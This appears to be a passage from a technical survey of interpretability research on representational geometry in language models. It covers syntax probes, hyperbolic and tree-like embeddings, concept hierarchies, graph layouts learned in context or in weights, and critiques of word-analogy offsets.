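*Derivational Probing* (2025) used structural probes to find the layers where different parts of the syntax tree appear in a network. It trained a probe for each layer on a weighted average of the activations up to that layer, then tracked the share of links each probe got right. The "expected layer" for a part of the tree is the average layer number, weighted by how much this share rises at each layer. For example, if the share rises by 20 percentage points at layer 2 and 10 at layer 5, the expected layer is 3.

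In both sizes of BERT, links inside short phrases such as "a major stir" appeared in earlier layers than links between the main verb and its direct dependents. BERT seemed to build the tree from the bottom up. In GPT-2, both kinds appeared at about the same layers. The two results aren't directly comparable because each GPT-2 activation reflects only the words so far, while BERT's activations reflect the whole sentence. The sentences were also fairly simple, with a single clause each.

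The study then looked for a connection with grammatical errors by giving BERT pairs such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" and the same sentence with "avoids", and checking to which version the model assigned a higher probability. BERT-base chose correctly in 984 of 1,000 cases and BERT-large in 983. The main verb's links tended to form earlier than usual when BERT-base failed and later than usual when BERT-large failed. *Derivational Probing* suggests that there is a best time to assemble the sentence as a whole. This conclusion is tentative because the models failed only 16 and 17 times, and the study did not alter the timing to see whether the errors changed.

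## Concept taxonomies and hyperbolic geometry

A taxonomy is a tree of concepts, in which a robin is a kind of bird and a bird is a kind of animal. Most of this research uses WordNet, a taxonomy that covers 82,115 nouns in chains of up to 20 links. A flat space with few dimensions has too little room for a tree of this size, so some researchers use hyperbolic space, a curved space in which volume grows much faster with distance than in flat space.

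### Why trees fit in hyperbolic space

A binary tree has 2^k nodes at depth k, so it has 1,024 at depth 10. If we draw it on paper with each level on a circle one unit further out than the last, the tenth circle has a circumference of 2πr, or about 63, so neighbouring nodes are 0.06 apart. In the hyperbolic plane, the circumference is 2π sinh(r), where sinh(r) = (e^r − e^(−r))/2. At radius 10 this is about 69,000, which leaves 68 units between neighbours.

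The Poincaré ball fits all of hyperbolic space inside a ball of radius 1. The distance between points u and v is

d(u, v) = arcosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)))

where arcosh is the inverse of cosh(r) = (e^r + e^(−r))/2. The denominator shrinks near the edge of the ball, so distances there become very large. A point halfway to the edge is 1.10 from the centre, one at 0.9 is 2.94 away and one at 0.99 is 5.29 away.

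Two points at 0.9 in perpendicular directions from the centre are 5.20 apart directly and 5.89 apart through the centre. At 0.99, the distances are 9.89 and 10.59. The detour adds about 0.69 in both cases, so it becomes a smaller fraction of the distance as the points move outward. In a tree, the only route between two branches passes through the node where they meet, so long hyperbolic distances behave much like path lengths in a tree.

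Rik Sarkar used this property in 2011 to embed any tree in the hyperbolic plane with as little distortion as desired. The construction puts the root at the centre and spaces its children evenly around it. It then moves the whole space by an isometry so that one child is at the centre, spaces that child's children evenly in the remaining directions, and repeats this for every node. Longer links reduce the relative error, because a direct path past a node is shorter than the path through it by only a limited amount. But longer links also require more numerical precision. With links of length 20, a node ten links from the root lies within 10⁻⁸⁶ of the ball's edge.

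### Gromov's four-point test

In 1987 the mathematician Mikhael Gromov gave a test of how tree-like a distance matrix is. Four points can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split has a sum, which is the distance within one pair plus the distance within the other. The score δ is half the difference between the largest sum and the second largest. In a tree those two sums are always equal, so δ is 0. Researchers often divide δ by the largest distance in the data so that the result doesn't depend on the units.

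| Four points | Distances | Three sums | δ | δ ÷ largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, eagle, dog and cat in a taxonomy | 2 within birds and within mammals, 4 across | 4, 8, 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Four towns on a ring road | 1 to a neighbour, 2 to the town opposite | 2, 2, 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Corners of a square | 1 along a side, 1.41 across | 2, 2, 2.83 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Four points equally far apart | 1 for every pair | 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 |

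The ring road has the highest relative score possible in any metric space. Ptolemy's inequality implies that the square has the highest relative score possible for straight-line distances in any number of dimensions.

Four points that are all the same distance apart pass the test perfectly, because their distances match those in a tree with four equal branches from one node. Points can therefore have a low score without having any hierarchy. For example, random vectors in 4,096 dimensions are all nearly the same distance apart, and a typical set of four has a relative score below 0.01.

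### Tree-like data, tree-like distances and curved space

Papers on this subject often conflate three claims. The first is that the data are tree-like, as WordNet's links nearly are. The second is that the distances between a model's vectors are tree-like, which the four-point test or a distance probe can check. The third is that the model's space is hyperbolic, meaning that the model computes distances in curved space. Ordinary language models instead compare vectors by inner products in flat space.

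A flat space with enough dimensions can hold any tree if squared distances stand for path lengths, as in the layout behind the structural probe, so tree-like distances don't require a curved space. Three flat dimensions can hold a large taxonomy if something other than distance encodes the links. In *The Geometry of Meaning*, Anabalón, Garcés and colleagues (2025) gave each WordNet noun two coordinates of space and one of time. A noun's ancestors had to lie in its past light cone, the region from which a light signal could reach it, and its parent was the closest of these by a measure that combines time and space. After choosing a single chain of ancestors for each noun, they recovered every chain exactly. The algorithm had the correct pairs as input, so the result shows that the space can hold the taxonomy but not that a model would learn to arrange it this way.

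### Poincaré embeddings and the Poincaré probe

Interest in hyperbolic word embeddings grew after *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations* (2017), in which Nickel and Kiela trained vectors on 743,241 pairs of WordNet nouns, one more general than the other. Training moved related nouns closer together than unrelated ones, but the pairs were not labeled to show which noun was more general. For each pair, they ranked one noun against unrelated nouns by distance from the other, with 1 as a perfect rank. The average rank was 4.9 for five-dimensional hyperbolic vectors and 1,157 for 200-dimensional Euclidean vectors. On pairs left out of training, the average ranks were 5.7 and 81.5.

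*Hyperbolic Large Language Models*, a survey by Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2025), describes the comparison as two hyperbolic dimensions against 200 Euclidean ones. The original experiment tested both hyperbolic and Euclidean spaces with 5 to 200 dimensions, and used two dimensions only for a picture of the mammals.

General nouns tended to lie nearer the centre, so the vectors also gave some indication of which concepts were more general. Nickel and Kiela combined closeness to the centre with the distance between vectors to predict people's ratings of how far one thing is a type of another, and achieved a correlation of 0.51, compared with 0.39 for Euclidean vectors. In 2021, Bansal and Benton reduced the apparent advantage of curvature by finding that high-dimensional Euclidean embeddings are competitive with hyperbolic ones at representing WordNet-like trees.

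*Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (Chen, Fu et al., 2021) applied the same geometry to syntax trees. Its Poincaré probe maps BERT's activations linearly to 64 dimensions, then maps the result into the Poincaré ball and fits squared hyperbolic distances to path lengths in the tree. At layer 16 of BERT-large, it recovered 85.9% of links, compared with 81.7% for the structural probe. The gain was larger for long sentences and disappeared as the curvature approached zero. On word vectors without context, the Poincaré probe did slightly worse than the structural probe (25.8% against 26.8%), so its advantage on BERT was not simply due to being a better parser.

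Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that BERT's syntax may not be Euclidean. However, the curvature comes from the probe, and BERT's own operations are flat. White and colleagues' non-linear distance and Hall Maudslay and colleagues' linear parser also recovered more links than the structural probe, so a better score from a hyperbolic probe isn't enough to show that the geometry is hyperbolic.

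### Categories as simplices and refinements at right angles

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) gave an account of hierarchy in flat space in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They worked with unembedding vectors. A language model has one for each token, and scores that token as a possible next token by taking the inner product of its vector with the final activation. From the vectors for words such as "dog" and "robin", they estimated a vector for each of 957 WordNet concepts in Google's Gemma model. A later version of the paper added LLaMA-3.

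The central prediction concerns a concept and a narrower one within it. Changing "bird" to "fish" should leave the probability that the model names an animal unchanged. This suggests that the vector for "bird" is the vector for "animal" plus a refinement at right angles to it:

ℓ(animal) · (ℓ(bird) − ℓ(animal)) = 0

They also predicted that the vectors for k alternatives form a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle and a tetrahedron. The vectors for "mammal", "bird", "reptile" and "fish" would be the corners of a tetrahedron. This holds if, for every way of dividing the probability among the alternatives, some input makes the model divide it that way. The measured vectors in Gemma fitted both predictions well.

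Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that almost any vectors would have shown this geometry. They repeated the analysis with five nonsense categories, each a list of about a hundred unrelated objects, and found the same right angles and simplices. They also found them when they used real categories with random, untrained unembedding vectors. The vectors for joy and sadness were nearly perpendicular too, although opposites should presumably point in opposite directions.

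The objection rests on a preparatory step called whitening, which rescales the unembedding vectors so that they vary equally in all directions. If there are at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening can make every token perpendicular to every other. Take six such tokens, a to f, each with a vector of length 1, and invent a category "blegg" that contains a, b and c. Let its vector be the average of those three. Its inner product with the vector for a is 1/3, and so is its inner product with itself, so the refinement from "blegg" to a is perpendicular to "blegg". (The blog version of *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* adds the three vectors instead of averaging them, in which case this relation fails.)

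Gemma has more tokens than dimensions (2,048), so whitening can't make all the token vectors perpendicular. But the cosine between two random vectors in that many dimensions is typically only about 0.02. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) similarly reports that in simulations with enough dimensions, vectors became nearly perpendicular whether or not the concepts were related. Simplices are even easier to get, because any four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane.

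These controls show that right angles and simplices can't be used to distinguish a real hierarchy from an invented one, at least after whitening, though Gemma may still have a hierarchy.

### Coarse-to-fine splitting from co-occurrence

The theory of word statistics provides a test that depends on the particular tree. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) assume that the more links separate two words in WordNet, the less often the words occur together relative to chance. They confirm that this holds on average and that the decline is roughly exponential.

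Consider seven words. "Organism" has the children "plant" and "animal", which have the children "flower" and "tree", and "bird" and "fish". Suppose the co-occurrence entry is 1 for a word with itself and halves with each link. As with the months, the embedding's principal components come from the eigenvectors of the table:

| Component | Eigenvalue | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.64 | Nothing: all seven words have the same sign |
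| 2 | 1.50 | Plants from animals |
| 3 and 4 | 0.75 each | Flower from tree, and bird from fish |
| 5 to 7 | 0.66, 0.38, 0.32 | Mostly levels of the tree |

The second eigenvector gives +1 to the three plant words, −1 to the three animal words and 0 to "organism". Multiplying each row of the table by these values and adding up the products confirms this. For "plant", the word itself contributes 1, the two kinds of plant 1/2 each, "animal" −1/4, and the two kinds of animal −1/8 each, for a total of 1.5. For "organism", the plant and animal contributions cancel. The same cancellation occurs at every branching point, so each split has its own components, which are zero outside that part of the tree. Nava and Wyart prove that for any full binary tree, the leading component of a higher split has an eigenvalue at least as large as that of a lower one, so broad distinctions appear before fine ones.

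This geometry is flat, and it compresses long distances. In the seven-word example, "flower" is 1.22 from "tree" and 1.37 from "bird", although the path to "bird" in the taxonomy is twice as long. The four words at the bottom of the taxonomy pass the four-point test exactly, so tree-like distances can arise without curvature.

To test the theory on real words, Nava and Wyart sampled binary subtrees of 15 words from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each root. For both word2vec-style embeddings and Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors, they compared the space spanned by the leading components with the space the theory predicts. Both matched the prediction much better than shuffled words did, across many parts of WordNet. But shuffling destroys all grouping, so part of the match could come from broad topics rather than the full tree. Nava and Wyart also excluded words with several meanings within the set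 and did not examine how context changes the vectors.

The same theory reproduces the approximate right angles of Park and colleagues. In Gemma, and in embeddings computed from the fitted decline alone, refinements were nearly perpendicular to the true parent concept but not to a randomly chosen parent. Comparing with a random parent doesn't resolve the objection about invented categories, because a child shares words with its parent, and that overlap is enough to produce the contrast. In the six-token example, the cosine between refinement and parent is 0 for a and its invented parent "blegg", but −0.5 if the parent is the average of d, e and f.

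### Are language models' embeddings hyperbolic?

Patil and colleagues cite δ values of 0.08 to 0.12 for token embeddings in several language models as evidence that these embeddings are hyperbolic. *HELM* (2025), which introduced language models built entirely in hyperbolic space, reports that token embeddings have negative Ricci curvature, a sign that the neighbourhoods of nearby points spread apart as branches do. Both results describe distances between embeddings and do not establish what kind of space a model computes in. The δ values are hard to interpret without a baseline, since random vectors can have lower ones.

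Patil and colleagues add that common, abstract tokens lie near the origin and rare, specific ones further out, as in a Poincaré embedding. But *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites earlier findings that frequent tokens have shorter vectors in general. "Animal" is more common than "beagle", so frequency alone could put it closer to the origin. Comparing general and specific words of equal frequency would show whether generality has an effect of its own.

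In *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the four-point test to activations in ten open models, using 2,000 sets of four tokens for each prompt and layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, median relative scores were about 0.995 in the middle layers and between 0.55 and 0.68 in the last layer. On programming problems, the last layer scored 0.44 in a version specialised for code and 0.68 in the base model. They conclude from these lower scores that distances become more tree-like towards the output, and that training on code makes them even more tree-like when the model processes code.

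The formula that Yang and colleagues give can't produce these scores. They used straight-line distances, for which δ divided by the largest distance never exceeds 0.29. Some researchers double δ, but that would raise the limit only to 0.59. The differences between layers and models may still reflect something real, but it is unclear what the scores measure.

### An audit of hyperbolic vision-language models

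A model that uses a hyperbolic distance formula may still gain little from the curvature. In *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?*, Kim, Kim and Jang (2026) examined seven released models from the MERU, HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP families. All seven learn to give an image and its caption similar vectors in hyperbolic space. The designers wanted general concepts near the origin and specific ones further out.

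Curvature matters only over long enough distances, which is why a flat map works for a town. Kim and colleagues measured length relative to curvature with u = √c · ρ, where −c is the curvature and ρ is a vector's length. Hyperbolic geometry stretches distances around the origin by a factor of u/arsinh(u), where arsinh is the inverse of sinh. This factor reaches 1.10 when u is about 0.84. The largest u they found for an image was 0.37, a stretch of only 2.2%, so all the models' embeddings lay in nearly flat space.

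The designers had set a minimum curvature, so Kim and colleagues trained new models with a much lower minimum. In HyCoCLIP, c fell from 0.1 to about 0.009 while the vectors grew longer, which left u at about 0.2. Performance on standard tasks such as matching images to captions changed little.

All three families also rely on entailment cones. Each general concept has a cone that opens away from the origin, and more specific concepts should fall inside it. Kim and colleagues found that the trained cones for text had opened almost to their maximum half-angle of 90°. A cone at 90° covers half the space, so few concepts fall outside the right cone even if the model has learned no hierarchy. Training can therefore satisfy the cone objective by lowering the curvature, which widens the cones. Removing that objective from MERU and HyCoCLIP slowed the fall in curvature but didn't stop it, so the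 objective can't be the only cause.

The audit also used 100 pairs of image classes to check whether specific concepts lie further out than their own parents. The released models did no better on true pairs than on shuffled ones. The test could reliably detect only differences of about 13.5 percentage points or more, so a weaker ordering could exist. One model, MERU-B, showed a small difference in vector length between general and specific concepts within the same branch. The angles between vectors reflected the taxonomy, and adding vector length to them did not detectably improve predictions of how far apart two classes were in the tree.

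## Graphs learned from their edges, and whether models use the geometry

Chains and trees are special cases of a graph, which is a set of nodes, some of them linked by edges. A network can learn a graph from its edges alone, by reading them in a prompt or by training on them. In both cases, researchers have found that nodes several edges apart are represented at sensible positions relative to each other in the activations, although no single edge contains that information. It is less clear whether networks use these layouts.

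### Random walks in a prompt

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a 4-by-4 grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a sequence of these words generated by a random walk on the grid, so each word was directly beside, above or below the one before it. They then averaged each word's activations over the last 50 tokens and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most.

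The words' representations were in no particular order after a short walk but formed a recognisable grid after a long one. When the model saw random pairs of neighbours from a ring of words, the representations formed a ring. "Apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but by layer 26 they were on nearly opposite sides of the ring, matching their positions in the graph.

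The new layout did not always replace the old one. When the researchers arranged the days of the week in a shuffled ring, the two largest components still showed the calendar order, and the shuffled ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough examples, the model's predictions followed the shuffled order, even though it was not the most visible layout.

### Dirichlet energy

Park and colleagues measured how well activations fit a graph by their Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between linked nodes:

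E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average activation for node i, and the sum covers every edge. (Their version counts each edge twice, which doubles the total.) In a chain of three nodes, A–B–C, with a single number for each node, the values 0, 1 and 2 give an energy of 1² + 1² = 2. The values 0, 2 and 1 give 2² + 1² = 5, because B is now further from A.

Low energy doesn't always mean a good layout. If all three nodes have the same value, the energy is 0, and dividing every value by 10 divides the energy by 100 without improving the layout. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by dividing the energy by the sum of squared distances between all pairs of nodes, linked or not. The two chains then score 2/6 and 5/6, and shrinking the values doesn't change the scores. Park and colleagues instead standardised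 the activations, which gave similar but noisier results.

Another way to exclude trivial solutions is to require that the values average zero and their squares add up to 1. The lowest-energy values for the chain are then −0.71, 0 and 0.71, which put the nodes in order. The only pattern that meets these requirements and is at right angles to this one is 0.41, −0.82 and 0.41, which has three times the energy. Both are eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix with each node's number of edges on the diagonal and −1 for each linked pair. For a ring, the two lowest-energy patterns are the same sine and cosine waves that put the months on a circle.

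Park and colleagues proved that if activations minimise the energy while keeping some minimum spread in several directions, their leading principal components are these patterns. In Llama, the first two components matched the predicted patterns with cosine similarities of 0.93 to 0.95 for the ring and grid, and about 0.75 for a hexagonal grid. The energy also reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at predicting valid next words. Park and colleagues hypothesise that the model performs a kind of energy minimisation as it processes text.

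They also changed the first two components of a word's activation to match another word's average. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word in 61% of cases on the ring and 57% on the grid, compared with 16% to 20% in the control conditions. Changing three components raised the figures to 77% and 68%. So these components affect the model's predictions but don't fully determine them.

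### Edges stored in weights

In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained networks from scratch on the edges of one fixed graph. In each training example, the network received a node and had to predict an adjacent one. A network can memorise these pairs in two ways.

The first is a lookup table. Each node u has an arbitrary vector Φ(u), nearly at right angles to all the others, and a weight matrix W stores the linked pairs. The score for node v after node u is Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v), which is high only if u and v are linked. The vectors themselves contain no information about the graph.

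Noroozizadeh and colleagues call the second geometric memory. In its simplest form, the score is Φ(u) · Φ(v), so linked nodes need similar vectors. Nodes two or three edges apart then tend to have similar vectors too, so the vectors encode relations that never appeared in training.

The researchers tested for geometric memory with a path-star graph, in which many separate paths of equal length start from one central node. Given the last node of a path, the network had to name the first node after the centre. If it stored the edges in a lookup table, it would have to trace the path back one edge at a time, and training on the final answer alone gives little guidance about the steps in between. But if all the nodes on a path have similar vectors, the network only has to find the central node's neighbour whose vector is most similar to the last node's.

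The networks learned all the edges and the answers for 75% of the paths. On the remaining paths, they reached up to 100% accuracy, even in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. Networks that receive a new path-star graph in each prompt fail at the same task even on small graphs. Geerts and colleagues found a similar contrast for ranks learned from neighbouring pairs.

The networks probably used the geometry to find these paths, because they failed when the researchers froze the node vectors at their random starting values. But freezing the vectors also leaves fewer weights to train, which could explain the failure.

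### Why a geometry forms

Noroozizadeh and colleagues considered several explanations for the geometry and rejected them:

- The questions about paths were not responsible, because the geometry also formed in networks trained only on edges.
- The networks had enough capacity for a lookup table. On small graphs, they memorised every edge even with frozen random vectors.
- A lookup table was not harder to learn. On a small path-star graph it formed in 2 training steps, while the geometry took about 100.
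- The geometry was not much more compact. For graphs with about as many edges as nodes, a lookup table is at most twice as complex by the measures they used.

They made more progress with a two-layer network that can't hold an ordinary lookup table. It resembles Node2Vec, an older method for turning a graph's nodes into vectors. Each vector had 100 numbers, which is more than the number of nodes, but training kept only a few of the graph's lowest-energy patterns. They call this preference a spectral bias, after the spectrum (set of eigenvalues) of the graph's matrix.

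The preference explains where the long-range information comes from. An adjacency matrix has a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 for every other pair, and its tenth power counts the ten-step routes between nodes. If one pattern has an eigenvalue of 2 and another has an eigenvalue of 1, the tenth power multiplies the first by 1,024 and leaves the second unchanged. The patterns that dominate the counts of long routes are therefore already in the adjacency matrix, and a network that keeps only those patterns approximates those counts.

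Some networks also learned patterns with negative eigenvalues, which alternate in sign from node to node, like 0.41, −0.82 and 0.41 in the chain. These patterns put neighbours far apart and nodes two edges apart close together. Judged by its distance matrix, such a network would seem not to have learned the graph, although a probe could still recover the smooth patterns. Adding an edge from each node to itself usually removed the alternating patterns.

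The spectral account is incomplete. Noroozizadeh and colleagues have only partly proved why the two-layer network keeps so few patterns, and the account doesn't explain why deeper networks develop a geometry after first learning a lookup table. Transformers' layouts are less tidy than those of the two-layer network, so the researchers conjecture that transformers end up with a mixture of lookup table and geometry. All the graphs were artificial, and it is unclear whether the findings extend to facts in ordinary text.

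### Layouts from a prompt that models struggle to use

Lepori and colleagues tested whether models can use the layouts they form while reading a prompt. They gave OLMo-2-13B and three sizes of Gemma 3 random walks over grids of 16 and 25 words, and random pairs of neighbours from lines of 16 and 25 words. As in the earlier study, the activations came to match the graphs.

The first task was to predict a valid next word. The models did this reliably when the walk was at the start of their own reply, directly before the prediction. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message, which put several formatting tokens between the walk and the answer. The activations matched the graph about equally well in both cases, so a poorer match can't explain the difference in performance.

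For the second task, the researchers added examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the word two rows below it, and asked the model to apply the rule to a new word. On the 4-by-4 grid, accuracy was about 40% for rules that moved one or two rows, only slightly better than the 33% expected from guessing. For the one-row rule, the 33% comes from choosing a random neighbour from the walk. For the two-row rule, it comes from choosing among the three words left after six different examples use 12 of the 16 words and the question uses one more.

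When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75% on the same grid, so they could work out the rules from examples. The layout also faded when the words reappeared in the examples, where their energy was higher than in the walk. Lepori and colleagues conclude that representations formed in context are largely "inert", meaning they are present in the activations but the model can't readily use them for a new task.

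They also gave the second task to GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could reason in writing before answering. These models did better on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models were nearly perfect when given the coordinates. All four models date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how today's models would do.

### Names and roles in short descriptions

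*Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) examined how models store relations from much shorter prompts. Each prompt stated two relations among three items, such as "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." Some questions tested relations that follow from these statements, such as whether Alice is Carol's grandmother. The 14 settings covered family trees, orderings such as age and height, interactions such as one gene activating another, and equivalences. The researchers tested 11 open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Models with more than about 10 billion parameters answered reliably in most settings, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

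To find out how the models stored the relations, Qin and colleagues combined activations from two prompts, in what they call mosaic experiments. In one, they took the prompt about Alice, Beth and Carol and replaced the activations at the first "Beth" with those at "Eve" from "Daisy has daughter Eve. Eve has daughter Fiona." The model then named Alice as Eve's mother and treated Carol as Eve's daughter, so Eve had taken over Beth's role in the family. If the model had attached the fact "has mother Daisy" to Eve, it should have named Daisy instead.

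The researchers proposed that the activation for a name n in a role s is approximately a sum:

a(n, s) ≈ φ_name(n) + φ_role(s)

If so, subtracting Daisy's activation as the grandmother from her activation as the granddaughter should cancel the name and leave only the change of role. When Qin and colleagues added this difference to Alice's activation and subtracted it from Carol's, the models answered as if Alice and Carol had swapped places. The method worked in most settings and models but sometimes failed for orderings, perhaps because tokens after the names contained copies of the original roles.

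A further experiment showed that models retrieve names and roles separately. Keys determine which earlier tokens attention draws on, and values supply the information from those tokens. In Gemma-3-27B, about 200 keys and values, roughly 1% of the total, were enough to link names with roles. Editing some of the values at "Alice" made the model name Daisy as Beth's mother while still naming Beth as Alice's daughter, two answers that don't fit together in any consistent family tree.

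### Stored links or coordinates

Qin and colleagues then asked whether a model infers a third relation from two stated ones by following stored links or by comparing positions it assigned while reading. These options resemble the two strategies Russin and colleagues distinguished for ordered items.

For a family, the position could be a generation number, with a daughter one higher than her mother. The test used two prompts that differ only in their first relation. The first says that Alice has daughter Beth, and the second that Alice has mother Beth. Both then say that Beth has daughter Carol. The researchers took the activations from the first prompt and replaced those from the second "has daughter" through "Carol" with the matching ones from the second prompt. The two hypotheses predict different results:

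| Activations | Alice | Beth | Carol | Carol is Alice's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 0 | 1 | 2 | granddaughter |
| Second prompt | 0 | −1 | 0 | sister |
| Combined, if the model stores positions | 0 | 1 | 0 | sister |
| Combined, if the model stores links | – | – | – | granddaughter |

If the model stores links, the replacement changes nothing, because the link from Beth to Carol is the same in both prompts. If it stores positions, the replacement carries over Carol's old position. Across settings and models, the answers generally matched the prediction for links.

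The clearest exceptions were in family trees. When the researchers swapped the two prompts' roles in Gemma-3-27B, the answers to two questions about Alice and Carol matched the prompt that had supplied Carol's activations, as expected if the model used positions. The answer to another question matched the links. The model also became less reliable on whether Beth was Carol's mother, although this was true in both prompts. Positions would explain this too, because Beth would be at −1 and Carol at 2, three generations apart. An extra copy of the link between Alice and Beth would not easily explain it.

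In Llama-3.1-70B, activations at the second relation word depended on both relations, while activations at the final name depended mainly on the latest relation. Models may therefore hold both kinds of information. Qin and colleagues don't know what determines which kind a model uses for a given question.

### How visible geometry and stored links can coexist

A model can predict the next word of a random walk without any layout of the graph. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* attributes the predictions to a rule that copies whichever word followed the current word earlier in the text. Consecutive words in a walk are neighbours in the graph, so the rule always gives a valid step. Induction circuits, which are groups of attention heads that work together, carry out this rule. The blog post reports that disabling these heads made the predictions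 much worse.

The geometry could be a by-product of the same circuits. These circuits include a previous-token head, which adds information about the preceding word to each word's activation. Suppose ten words on a ring start with perpendicular vectors of length 1, so every squared distance is 2. Each occurrence of a word in a walk follows one of its two neighbours, so averaging many occurrences adds about half of each neighbour's vector to the word's own. The squared distances become 1 for neighbours, 2.5 for words two links apart and 3 for all other pairs. The first two principal components then place the ten words evenly around a circle and account for 60% of the variation. The blog post similarly recreated the geometry by mixing neighbours' random vectors once.

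Park and colleagues had rejected copying as an explanation because accuracy did not rise as it would if a model could copy a word's neighbours after seeing the word once or twice. But an induction circuit might need more repetitions than that. Their intervention doesn't rule out copying either, because giving one word the components of another may simply make the model look up what followed the other word earlier in the prompt.

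Copying would also explain the results of Lepori and colleagues. The rule works when the current word of the walk comes last in the input. If several formatting tokens follow that word, the last token is no longer part of the walk, so there is nothing useful to copy.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that models both copy and infer the graph. They gave a model walks that mixed two graphs and found both layouts in its activations at once, in directions at right angles to each other. Replacing activations in late layers almost completely transferred a preference for one graph. Adding the difference between the two graphs' activations shifted predictions as intended, while adding control vectors of the same length did not. These results make it harder to dismiss the graph signal as irrelevant, but activations in late layers may already contain the results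 of copying, so replacing them can't show how the model arrived at its preference.

A more direct test of whether a model uses the layout would move a word to a distant position in it while leaving the word's identity and the earlier word pairs unchanged. If the predictions still followed those pairs, the layout would be a by-product. The evidence that models use the geometry is stronger when training has stored the graph in the weights, because the networks of Noroozizadeh and colleagues found paths they had not been shown in training, and the prompt contained no edges to copy.

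## Relations as vector offsets and affine maps

Most of the graphs that networks learned from their edges had only one kind of edge, but facts involve many kinds of relation. Paris is the capital of France, north of Lyon and older than Brasília, and the distance between two items' activations doesn't show which relation holds between them. One simple proposal is that each relation has its own offset, a fixed vector that can be added to one item's vector to get the other's.

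### The parallelogram

If the offset from "man" to "woman" equals the offset from "king" to "queen", the four vectors are the corners of a parallelogram, and king − man + woman = queen. For example, if "man" is at (1, 1), "woman" at (2, 4), "king" at (5, 2) and "queen" at (6, 5), both offsets are (1, 3), and king − man + woman = (5 − 1 + 2, 2 − 1 + 4) = (6, 5), the position of "queen".

Like distances, offsets don't change when the origin moves, so in that sense they are relational. But an offset also has a direction, and the numbers that describe a direction depend on the axes. If we rotate all four points a quarter turn anticlockwise, both offsets become (−3, 1). They still match each other, but adding the old offset to the new position of "king" gives a point far from "queen".

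Saying that two sets of representations share an offset is also a stronger claim than saying that they have similar arrangements. Cowley and colleagues compared water words with temperatures and found similar arrangements but almost no shared direction.

### The analogy test and its critics

*Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) reported that word vectors from a neural language model had relation-specific offsets, and that king − man + woman was very close to "queen". Completing analogies like this became a standard test of word embeddings. Given a pair such as Athens and Greece (a and a\*) and a new word such as Baghdad (b), a program computes a\* − a + b and finds the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. The answer is correct if that word is Iraq (b\*).

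Linzen's *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (2016) showed that a word analogy can be answered correctly even when the offsets don't match. Researchers normally exclude the three input words (a, a\* and b) from the possible answers. When Linzen allowed them, the nearest word was b itself in 93% of cases and a\* in another 5%. With the usual exclusions, overall accuracy was about 60%. But for plurals, choosing the nearest neighbour of b, with no offset at all, was right 70% of the time. Moving in the opposite direction from the offset was right 45% of the time, because "bananas" is so close to "banana" that it can remain the nearest allowed word. The offset still beat these baselines in every category.

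Linzen also ran the analogies backwards. A consistent offset should work equally well in both directions, but accuracy for well-known capitals fell from 90% to 53%. Accuracy was low for many relations even in the forward direction, and was only 13% in the worst category. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, argued against using offsets to model linguistic relations at all, partly because success depended on how similar the words already were.

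Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, accepted that the test was flawed but defended the regularities. Write oₐ for the offset a\* − a, and o_b for b\* − b. The inner product between the landing point and the correct answer is then

(b + oₐ) · b\* = b · b\* + oₐ · o_b + oₐ · b

Only the middle term compares the two offsets. In practice, the first term, which measures how similar b and b\* are, was by far the largest, so high scores mostly reflected that similarity.

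But allowing the input words as answers makes the test too strict. Suppose all the vectors have length 1 and the two words in each pair are equally similar. Then, by the formula, b\* scores higher than b only if the angle between the offsets is less than 60°. Random directions in a space of 300 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so two offsets 70° apart would be much closer in direction than random ones and still fail the test.

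Offsets can also be parallel for mismatched pairs. If all the countries are in one region and all the capitals are in another, the offset from France to Beijing will be roughly parallel to the one from China to Paris. Fournier and colleagues therefore checked whether the offsets of true pairs were more parallel than those of shuffled pairs, which I think is a fairer test than the original. Several popular embeddings passed it on a benchmark of forty relations, though part of their earlier success may have come from the separate regions.

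### Parallelograms from independent attributes

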